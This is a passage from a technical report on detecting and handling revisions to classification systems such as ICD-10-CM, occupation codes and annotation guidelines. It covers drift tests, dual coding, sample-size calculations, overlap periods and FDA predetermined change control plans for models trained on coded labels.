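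| US injury codes, 2023 | Advance notice | Checking that each code number is valid |
| Amazon's annotation guidelines | The company made the change itself | Any monitor of searches and products |

No single check would have caught all seven. The cheapest checks rely on documents and version numbers, so they come first.

### Announced revisions

A team should store the version of the category system with every label. HL7's *Terminology Fundamentals*, a guide from a standards body for health data exchange, explains that systems can send a code without its version only if codes never change meaning. Some codes in older versions of ICD-9-CM were retired and later reused for something else. Version numbers also need a consistent format, because software will treat "02.5" and "2-5" as different versions.

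A search box caused the fall in psychosis diagnoses, and a grouper caused the jump in recorded heart attacks. The record should therefore identify the versions of the coding rules, the grouper, the form and the data-entry software, as well as the code list.

Owners of official category systems usually announce revisions in advance. In June 2026, CMS notified Medicare claims contractors of diagnosis codes that would take effect on 1 October, in its *October 2026 (2027 File) Update of the International Classification of Diseases* (2026). The new codes apply by date of service or discharge, so a claim for a September visit uses the old codes even if it arrives in November. A monitor that sorts claims by arrival date would therefore show the sudden change as a gradual one.

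The next step is to compare the new release with the previous one, checking both whether each code is still listed and whether it can still be used on a bill. ACDIS's *ICD-10-CM code set for fiscal year 2027 released*, a notice for specialists in clinical documentation, counts 190 new codes, 30 deleted ones and four revised ones. According to HCC Buddy's *FY2027 ICD-10-CM*, a software vendor's comparison of the official files, 15 of the 30 deleted codes are gone from the list. The other 15 remain as headings, which coders can no longer use on a bill, so a program that looked only for missing codes would overlook them.

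The names of codes also need checking. *Formal Descriptions and Adaptive Mechanisms for Changes in Controlled Medical Vocabularies* (online 2018) distinguishes minor name changes from major ones and treats the reuse of a code as a separate type of change. Software can list every code whose name has changed, but a person usually has to judge whether the meaning has changed too.

Sometimes only the instructions change. Electronic Health Reporter, a trade publication, reports that the April 2026 update of ICD-10-CM left every diagnosis code unchanged but altered how coders order diagnoses and which ones can appear together. To catch such a change, a team has to read the addenda, the line-by-line list of edits that the CDC publishes along with a conversion table and coding guidelines. The *ICD-10-CM Tabular List of Diseases and Injuries 2023 Addenda*, for example, inserts the words "if applicable"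 into an instruction to add a second code for dementia, which could change how often that code appears.

### Checks on the data

A supplier of labels may change its guidelines without telling its customers, and an announced revision can have effects that nobody announced. These checks use the data instead:

| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Codes that appear or vanish | Splits, additions and retired codes | Redefinitions, reused codes and moves between existing codes |
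| A step in newly coded counts at one date | One-way moves and many redefinitions | Equal exchanges and staggered changes |
| Jumps in fine categories while broad totals hold steady | Splits and moves within a broad group | Moves between broad groups |
| A fall in the model's confidence | Unfamiliar codes or wording in the inputs | Revised targets, if the model is frozen |
| A change in the inputs typical of a category | Moves, exchanges and redefinitions | Changes that depend on facts missing from the inputs |
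| New disagreements between a frozen model and new labels | Most revisions of the targets | Revisions where the model was already unreliable |

A missing code is weak evidence of a revision, because rare codes often go unused by chance. If a code averages λ cases a month and the cases are independent, it will be absent in a given month with probability e^(−λ). With 1,000 codes that average three cases each, about 50 will be missing in a typical month. The share of records with unfamiliar codes is a better signal, because it hardly changes when one rare code turns up but jumps when a new version arrives.

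A search for steps should use newly assigned labels and look at each source separately, since states or hospitals that adopt a rule at different times can produce a smooth national trend. In *Detecting shifts in your data*, Mejia and Gornet describe a simpler monitor that keeps a running tally of a model's predictions and raises an alarm when the mix differs too much from what is expected. They tested it by removing some of the zeros from a set of handwritten digits. If the model is frozen, the tally could reveal a revision of the input codes but not a revision of the targets.

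Comparing fine categories with broad ones works well when a revision rearranges cases within a chapter, as happened in October 2015. It fails when a disease changes chapter, as stroke did in ICD-11. A real change can produce the same pattern. For example, a new laboratory test might let doctors name the exact type of an infection they used to record as unspecified.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its target categories have been revised. The share of US injury codes assigned automatically fell in 2023 only after the Bureau had retrained its model or changed how much it trusted the model.

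When a revision replaces some of a category's members without changing the total, the category's typical inputs can reveal the change. Suppose category A has 600 businesses, of which 150 sell online. A revision moves those 150 out and brings in 150 market stalls. The count is still 600, but the share of online sellers falls from 25% to zero. If the category had only become more common, its typical members would have looked much the same as before. An ageing population would also change the typical inputs, but probably in many categories at once.

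The last check in the table compares the coders' labels with the frozen model's. In the earlier example of 1,000 records, moving 150 from A to B lowered accuracy from 90% to 78%. It also raised the number of records that the model labels A and the coders label B from 40 to 175, while disagreements in the other direction fell from 60 to 45. Tracking disagreements for each pair of categories therefore gives a clearer signal than overall accuracy and also shows where the records went.

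Comparing predicted totals with actual ones can also help detect a revision. *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2021) covered 15 studies of clinical models whose data had changed over time. All 11 studies that checked calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match actual rates, found that it had worsened. Only three of the 12 that checked how well the model separated patients with and without the outcome found a decline. The changes had many causes, but a rule that simply makes a diagnosis more common would have a similar effect.

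Improvements in performance are worth investigating too, such as the jumps that came with new tumour codes in the cancer registries. To look for causes, Zhou and colleagues plotted performance over time and, below it on the same time axis, the weight and frequency of each important input.

### Why monitoring the inputs is not enough

Suppose a revision replaces only the definition of the labels. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the inputs that arrive afterwards, and let R be the set of all input sequences that would make a monitor raise an alarm. The designers of the monitor fixed R in advance, so the probability of an alarm is

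P((x₁, …, xₙ) ∈ R),

which depends only on the joint distribution of the inputs. That distribution is the same with the revision as without it. Therefore

P(alarm | revision) = P(alarm | no revision).

The right-hand side is the false-alarm rate, so the monitor does no better than an alarm that goes off at random at the same rate. More data or a more sophisticated test cannot change this. The proof also covers a frozen model's predictions, confidence scores and internal representations, because the model calculates all of them from x.

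Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, used 1.37 million loans to test four monitors, which tracked inputs, scores, confidence and the uncertainty of predictions. Altering the inputs changed their readings substantially. When only the link between inputs and outcomes changed, all four gave exactly the same readings as before in every period. This result was guaranteed because the monitors received identical inputs, so the experiment is more a check on the software than new evidence.

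Researchers who build these monitors know this limit well. Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues (2024) state it in *A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* before testing seven such detectors, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states it too. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors without labels rely on the assumption that the inputs and the right answers often change together.

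That assumption sometimes holds for a revision. For example, a new form may lead people to describe their cases differently, and a monitor of the inputs could detect that. But if Amazon's annotators start to accept a neighbouring clothing size, shoppers have no reason to search differently. The only way to detect such a change is to obtain new labels or read the new guidelines.

### Standard drift tests

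Some standard tests compare the inputs of two periods. One of the most common is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts a feature such as age into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of old records in bin i and qᵢ the share of new ones. By convention, a value above 0.2 raises an alarm. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test instead uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Another method trains a classifier to tell old records from new ones, and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

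Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five of these tests daily for 30 days on census data in which nothing changed. With 50 records a day, PSI raised an alarm every day. It did so on 12 days with 150 records, on fewer than two with 200, and on none with 300. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone gives each feature an average PSI of about 9/n, which is 0.18 for 50 records and close to the conventional threshold. Staff at a small clinic that used this threshold would get so many false alarms that they would learn to ignore the monitor.

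The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and detected the largest simulated change in age up to 90% of the time. The false alarm rate looks too low, because testing fourteen independent features at the 5% level should produce an alarm on about half the days. Singh writes that correcting for the number of features greatly reduced false alarms, but the published counts are identical with and without the correction, so the software may have applied a correction in both cases.

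Other tests track a model's errors, which requires labels. DDM, for example, raises an alarm when the error rate rises well above its lowest level so far. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten such detectors on 16 datasets and found gradual changes harder to detect than sudden ones. The results also depended on the model being monitored. On one dataset, DDM ranked first of three detectors with one model and last with another.

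A revision can lower a model's error rate. If the owner of a category system merges two categories that the model often confused, the error rate falls once the team combines the matching outputs, but monthly counts from before and after the merger are not comparable. Iovine and colleagues hold that only a rise in errors should trigger an alarm, which makes sense for maintaining accuracy but would miss this kind of revision.

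A more useful design for this purpose separates changes in the inputs from changes in the labels. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, trains two classifiers to guess whether a record comes from the old period or the new one. One receives only the input, and the other receives the input and the label. If the label improves the guess, the relation between inputs and labels has changed. With Z for the period,

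I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The first term on the right is the change in the inputs. The second is zero when P(y | x) has stayed the same, however far the inputs have moved.

One of Oda's tests changes the threshold in a labelling rule, much as a bank might change its limit for flagging transactions. ADWIN, a common error-based detector, missed 60% of these changes, and a detector that used only the inputs missed all of them. The two-classifier method detected the change in all 30 runs that had one and gave no false alarms in 40 runs, though it needed 500 to 1,650 records to react. Delaying the labels by 2,000 records delayed the alarm by the same amount.

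Oda's method can return a third result, "incomparable", for periods whose inputs barely overlap. Raw hospital codes from before and after October 2015 would get this result, because almost any code identifies its period. An analyst would have to translate both sets of codes into shared categories before checking whether the relation between illness and outcome had changed.

These tests mostly used artificial data, which may be misleading. In *Real vs. Virtual Drift*, Hinder, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2026) found that on artificial data, changes in the labelling rule did more damage than changes in the inputs, but on data based on real records, they did slightly less damage for most models. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes that real data rarely come with known dates of change. Official revisions could supply these dates, so developers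 could test detectors on the insurance claims of 2015 or the injury reports of 2023.

*The Window Dilemma* argues that apparent drift depends on which periods one compares and can rarely be confirmed in practice. Known dates would also help with this objection. For a suspected revision, the comparison can start on the date of the new rules, and a phone call to the owner may be enough to confirm it.

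### Revision or real change

Even a perfect drift test shows only that the relation between inputs and labels has changed, not why. A new treatment that saves lives changes that relation, and so does a new coding rule. The date of the change isn't enough to identify the cause either, because US diagnosis codes change at the start of the federal fiscal year, when other rules may change too.

A comparison category is useful if the revision didn't change it but everything else affected it as much as the revised category, as with the occupation codes in the injury survey. A category that received some of the moved cases is a bad choice. If 150 records move from A to B, A falls by 150 and B rises by 150, so using B as the comparison gives an estimated effect of 300 instead of 150.

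Sources independent of the codes, like the laboratory tests and prescriptions in the study of veterans' diagnoses, can show whether the world changed. Payments calculated from the codes are not independent.

The most direct test is to give current coders a sample of old records without showing them the old codes. Because the records themselves are the same, if the coders now systematically choose different categories, the rules, the software or the coders have changed. The test works even if the supplier of the labels won't say what it changed, and the old records are easy to mix in with new ones.

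### How many records to code twice

If a revision moved a share m of all records, a random sample of n contains at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If a revision moves a share m of records to a different category, a random sample of n records has a 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ chance of including at least one of them. For m = 1% and n = 300, that chance is 95%. Reaching 95% takes about 3/m records when m is small, so detecting a revision that moves 0.1% of records takes about 3,000. If a sample of 300 contains no moved records, the true share is probably below 1%.

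Detecting a revision takes far fewer records if another check has already pointed to a category. Suppose a revision moves 15% of a category that makes up 2% of all records, or 0.3% of the total. A random sample of 300 from all records has only a 59% chance of including a moved record, while a random sample of 20 from that category has a 96% chance.

Estimating the size of a move takes more. For a margin of error d with 95% confidence,

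n = 1.96² · m(1 − m) / d².

With m = 15% and d = 2 percentage points, n is about 1,225. A margin of one point would take about 4,900.

These formulas assume that coders make no mistakes. In the US injury survey, pairs of experts agreed only about 70% of the time, so two experts would code about 90 of 300 records differently even without a revision. That number would vary by chance by about 8 in either direction, which is more than the three records moved by a 1% revision. To detect small revisions, it is therefore better to have one expert read each record once and apply both sets of rules, if both sets are available.

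If the new rules are secret, the direction of the differences can help. Suppose that coders reassess 300 old records from categories A and B, sampled in their usual proportions, and 60 get a different code. If the rules and the coders' habits are the same as before, about as many should go from A to B as from B to A. With b records going one way and c the other, a value of

(b − c)² / (b + c)

above 3.84 would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. A split of 42 to 18 gives 9.6, which is strong evidence that the coding has changed. An equal exchange would pass this test, but it would raise the total number of differences above the coders' usual level.

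## How to carry a model and its monitoring across a revision

A team that knows about a revision can keep its frozen model and translate around it, or it can give the model something new to learn from. Earlier cases tested six responses, each of which works only under certain conditions:

| Response | What has to be true | Cost | How it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the frozen model's output into the new categories | The crosswalk's proportions fit the population. For single cases, the new label must also not depend on the input once the old label is known | Very low once the proportions exist | Removed nearly all of the false fall in US pneumonia deaths, but could not separate judges from lawyers |
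| Translate new inputs back into the old codes | Each new code fits inside one old code, and coders follow the mapping | Low, but every release needs a new table | Boston diagnoses translated back to ICD-9 were as easy to predict as the originals, though they were targets there, not inputs |
| Use broad categories that both versions share | Few cases cross the boundaries, and nobody needs the detail | Low, apart from the lost detail | No broad chapter jumped by 20% in October 2015, but stroke changes chapter in ICD-11 |
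| Relabel old data | The stored records contain the facts that decide the new label | Moderate with language models, high with experts | The French industry classifier got back to about 80% accuracy |
| Label new data | Enough new cases arrive, including rare ones | High, and slow | The US injury coder was still recovering two years later |
| Give the model the new definitions | The model follows the text even where it conflicts with earlier training | Few labels, more computing | Llama Guard 4 judged an image correctly under both of two policies 1.6% of the time, and a model trained for this 72.1% |

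### Which response suits which use

For monthly totals, translating the output is often enough, provided that the proportions come from dual-coded cases in the same population.

The proportions are little help for individual decisions. A team can instead translate the one-to-one codes with a table and relabel the rest, as the French statistics office did. The team should still have people check a sample of the one-to-one records for mistakes in the old codes.

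Most of the low-effort methods work badly for rare categories, and labelling random records finds few examples of them. If a new category contains one record in 5,000, finding 50 examples at random means labelling about 250,000 records. If the crosswalk shows that all the new category's records come from an old category with 2% of the records, labelling within that old category takes only about 5,000. A crosswalk can therefore guide the labelling even if it is too ambiguous to translate old labels into new ones.

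When a revision redefines a category but keeps its code, the crosswalk maps the code to itself, so translating the labels changes nothing. If the new rule is explicit and the records contain the facts needed to apply it, a program can relabel them exactly. Otherwise, people have to apply the new rule to a sample, or the team has to give the model the new definition. The test set should then consist of cases where the old and new rules give different labels.

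A team can also use different responses at different times. It can translate inputs or fall back on broad categories on the first day, while relabelling and collecting new labels take months.

### Shared categories in a study of AI and jobs

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, studied whether employment has fallen in the occupations where AI can do more of the work. They had language models from three companies rate each occupation's tasks at four stages of AI, from pre-chatbot machine learning to AI agents. An occupation's change in exposure is the increase in its score from the first stage to the last, on a 100-point scale.

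The employment figures cover 2017 to June 2026 and come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households. In January 2020 the survey adopted new occupation codes based on a 2018 revision. To join the two periods, the researchers used harmonized codes from the research data project IPUMS, which converts every year's codes to the 2010 version.

Each 2018 code leads to exactly one harmonized code, so nobody has to guess a successor. A harmonized code h that collects several 2018 codes gets their average exposure,

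E_h = Σ w_k · E_k, summed over the 2018 codes k that lead to h,

where w_k is the share of h's workers who have code k. The weights come from survey records since January 2020, which carry both codes.

Of the 451 harmonized codes in the analysis, 409 draw on a single 2018 code and cover 82.1% of person-months (one person in one monthly survey). Another 28 draw on two codes and 14 on three or more. Within each of these 42 merged codes, the largest and smallest changes in occupations' exposure typically differ by 4.7 points. In a tenth of them the gap is at least 15.7 points, more than the standard deviation of about 12 across all occupations, so a merged code's average can describe its individual occupations poorly.

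Seventeen old codes, including those for gaming managers, computer operators and brokerage clerks, end in December 2019 and have no successor. Dominski and colleagues left them out because they have no exposure score. Leaving them out hardly affects the totals, because they account for only about 0.1% of employment over the whole period. But the workers still had jobs in January 2020, and coders had to put them under other codes, whose counts would have risen slightly. A harmonized code that draws on a single 2018 code can therefore still cover different workers before and after the switch.

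The main finding is that between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each additional standard deviation of exposure. Both dates come after the switch to the new codes, so the switch could not have caused the fall. Using only the one-to-one codes gave a similar estimate, and using the 2018 codes gave 7.3% instead of 8.2%.

Harmonizing matters more for the study's placebo test, which checks whether the same occupations were already losing young workers before chatbots. The test compares late 2018 to 2019 with late 2021 to 2022, so it crosses the revision. The estimate was close to zero (−0.7%, with a standard error of 2.1). This test can't be reproduced with the 2018 codes alone, because data using them begin in 2020.

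One could check the harmonized codes by looking for jumps between the last quarter of 2019 and the first of 2020, but a typical occupation has only about a hundred respondents per quarter. If we treat the two quarters as independent samples, the standard error of the change is about √(1/100 + 1/100), or 14%, so only a jump of more than about 28%, or two standard errors, would stand out. Broad categories would be easier to check because they have more respondents.

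### Thresholds and baselines belong to a version

A model that survives a revision can still have a monitor that no longer works. Suppose a hospital records an infection 100 times a month on average and raises an alarm above 130. If the count follows a Poisson distribution, that is three standard deviations above the average. A revision with a comparability ratio of 0.7 lowers the average to 70. With the old threshold, infections would have to rise by 86% to set off the alarm, compared with 30% before. The new threshold should be

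70 + 3 × √70 ≈ 95.

With a ratio of 1.5, the average would be 150 and the old threshold would give a false alarm nearly every month. The ratio is an estimate, which adds uncertainty. If the ratio of 0.7 has a standard error of 0.05, the expected count of 70 has a standard error of 5, and the threshold becomes 70 + 3 × √(70 + 25), or about 99.

Error rates by group need the same treatment. Suppose a model with two categories correctly classifies 90% of both men's and women's records, and a revision moves 5% of the men's records and 20% of the women's. By the earlier formula, m(2a − 1), accuracy falls by 4 points for men and 16 for women. An auditor would find a 12-point gap that did not exist before the revision, although the model still classifies every record the same way. The gap still matters if the new categories determine how people are treated, but the remedy is to update the model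 for the new rules rather than look for bias in the old training data.

Accuracy at launch is a valid baseline only for scores measured against the same version of the labels. Suppose a frozen model scores 90% against the old labels and 78% against the new ones, and its replacement scores 88% against the new ones. The replacement is ten points better under the current rules, but comparing its 88% with the original 90% would make it look worse.

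The team should therefore store each threshold and baseline with the version of the category system, the model and the sample behind it. Version numbers can also show how serious a change is. WebGME Taxonomy's *Evolving Taxonomies*, a guide for software that tags data, recommends a new major version when a category is deleted or moved, a minor version when one is renamed, and only a "patch" when one is added. This scheme works for stored tags, which remain valid after an addition, but it suits monitoring poorly because a new category can take cases from an old one, as "driveway" did from "sidewalk". The guide also doesn't list changes to a category's rule that leave its name the same. A team that monitors counts should treat any change that moves cases as a major one.

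WebGME Taxonomy also advises marking old categories as deprecated instead of deleting them. That keeps old records readable, but the monthly count in a deprecated category will still fall to zero.

### An overlap period

During an overlap period, a team runs both versions at once. A workable order is:

1. Before the new rules take effect, trained coders assign new codes to a sample of recent cases that already have old ones.
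2. The updated model runs on live cases alongside the frozen one, but staff act only on the frozen model's answers.
3. When the new rules take effect, the two models swap roles. The frozen model continues for a few months on cases translated back into the old codes, so that the old series overlaps with the new one.
4. The team recomputes the alarm thresholds, the error rates for each group, the calibration and any confidence cut-off for automatic decisions.
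5. It repeats the dual coding and the calculations later, because coders' habits take time to settle.

The dual-coded sample has to be large enough for each category that the team monitors. If the cases moving in and out add up to a share e of a category's N old cases in the sample, the standard error of the comparability ratio is roughly √(e/N). With e at 0.3, a standard error of 0.05 requires 120 old cases. For a category with 1% of all records, that requires a random sample of 12,000. Sampling more heavily from the category reduces the work, but the sample also needs cases from the neighbouring categories in the crosswalk, because the category's old members alone would not include the cases that move in.

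US wage statistics had a long overlap between old and new occupation codes, without dual coding. Job Center of Wisconsin's *Implementing the 2018 SOC in the OEWS program Estimates* explains that each year's figures combine six rounds of data collected over three years. The May 2019 figures used four rounds coded under the 2010 occupation system and two under the 2018 system. The May 2020 figures used two rounds under the 2010 system and four under the 2018 system. The May 2021 figures were the first to use the new codes for all six rounds.

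For the two mixed years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published "hybrid" occupations broad enough to cover both systems. One combined software developers with software testers, and another combined data scientists, who had just got their own code, with other mathematical occupations. Data scientists therefore had no separate figure until 2021, more than two years after the survey began using their code. Because each employer's answers had codes from only one system, the overlap also did not show how many workers moved between occupations.

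The Bureau gave the combined software occupation its own code, 15-1256, but Wisconsin's website published the same figures under 15-1252, which covers only software developers in the 2018 system. If the site kept using 15-1252 in 2021, a program tracking that code would show a false drop when the figures stopped including testers.

### Series breaks and sign-off

Adjusting a series can add too much error for it to be useful across a revision. If the comparability ratio is C with standard error s, the adjustment adds a margin of error of about 1.96 · s/C to any comparison across the revision. With a ratio of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.06, the margin is about 15%. A monitor that has to detect changes of 10% cannot use that series across the revision, so the team should declare a series break and start a new baseline.

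A break is also better if the ratio differs widely between sites or groups, as it did for the pregnancy checkbox, or if nobody coded any cases twice. The team can still publish a continuous series for broader categories, but it should give the new detailed series a new identifier, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did for injuries.

The team that trained the updated model should not be the only one to approve it. Whoever is responsible for the decisions, such as a hospital's clinical lead, should approve the switch, and whoever publishes the figures should decide whether to adjust them or mark a break in the series. Both need to see the results from the dual-coded sample, including the categories where results got worse. The plan should also name a person who can switch back to the frozen model, which is possible only while the team can still translate new cases into the old codes.

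### Approval in advance for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a manufacturer to get a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the manufacturer can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. If the FDA does so, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

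The FDA issued its current guidance on these plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The FDA recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in a law firm's summary, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, that the guidance also covers labelling and includes a flowchart and example scenarios.

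The previous version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), had the same three parts. In it, the FDA asked manufacturers to set acceptance criteria in advance and to test on data independent of the training data, generally from other sites. If a manufacturer does not or cannot follow its plan, for example because a retrained model misses its targets, the FDA treats this as a deviation. Making the change anyway would probably require a new application, and selling the changed device without one could be illegal. Manufacturers may decide not to make a planned change. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the 2024 guidance added a section on version control.

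A change of codes seems to fit such a plan best when the codes are inputs. US diagnosis codes change every October, so a manufacturer knows when its device will need a new mapping, and the device's purpose stays the same. But the FDA expects a plan to list specific changes, and future years' codes do not exist yet. A manufacturer could instead specify the update procedure and its limits. For example, the plan might cover yearly updates that alter the inputs of at most 2% of patients, but not a move to ICD-11. The FDA may or may not accept this, but manufacturers can ask for its view before they apply.

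Revised targets are harder to plan for. If the new rules change which patients count as having the disease a device detects, the device's intended use may change too, and a change in intended use generally requires a new application.

The most useful evidence for a change of input codes would be records coded under both versions, from hospitals that did not supply the training data. The manufacturer would run the device on each patient twice, once with each set of codes, and compare the results. If the two runs disagree for a share d of the n patients with the disease, the change in sensitivity (the share of these patients that the device finds) has a margin of error of about

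1.96 × √(d/n).

If results under the two codings disagree for 6% of patients with the disease, a sample of about 580 such patients would be enough to measure the change to within 2 percentage points. If 3% of all patients have the disease, finding that many would require coding about 19,000 records twice, unless the hospitals can select patients by a diagnosis confirmed in some other way. The plan would also need criteria for important patient groups and for individual hospitals, because coders at different sites can apply the same codes differently.

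These plans cover changes that a manufacturer makes. If a hospital adopts new codes and the manufacturer doesn't modify the device, the plan doesn't apply, even though the device receives different inputs. Detecting this change requires monitoring after release. FDA (2026) has asked for comments on such monitoring for devices that use generative AI. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency also plans to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use, which has been a draft since January 2025. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for these plans, so other countries may adopt similar ones.

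### Whether to delay

A hospital that bills Medicare must use the current year's codes, but a team can choose when to update its own model, and statistical offices can often choose when to switch their surveys. The US wage survey began using the 2018 occupation codes in November 2018, and the household survey began using them 14 months later.

Delaying the switch gives a team time to code cases twice, test its software and correct the crosswalk. Suppose, as an invented example, that outdated categories cause 200 wrong decisions a month. A team that switches at once with little training data makes 800 extra wrong decisions a month for six months, or 4,800 in total. A team that first spends three months on dual coding makes 600 while it waits and then 300 a month for six months, or 2,400 in total. Waiting another year without further preparation would add 2,400 and cancel the gain.

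The benefit comes from the preparation, because new labels do not appear while everyone still uses the old codes. For example, the two postponements of the US hospital codes produced little dual coding.

Waiting can also make the eventual jump larger, as US statisticians expected for Alzheimer's deaths between 1996 and 1999. Every month of delay adds records that may later need relabeling and makes the data harder to combine with sources that have already switched.

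A short delay is reasonable if it has a fixed end and dual coding starts immediately. It is much harder to justify when the revision adds something urgent, such as a new danger on a chatbot's hazard list. In that case, the company can have people apply the new rule to a sample of messages straight away and use their decisions to train and test the classifier that will take over.
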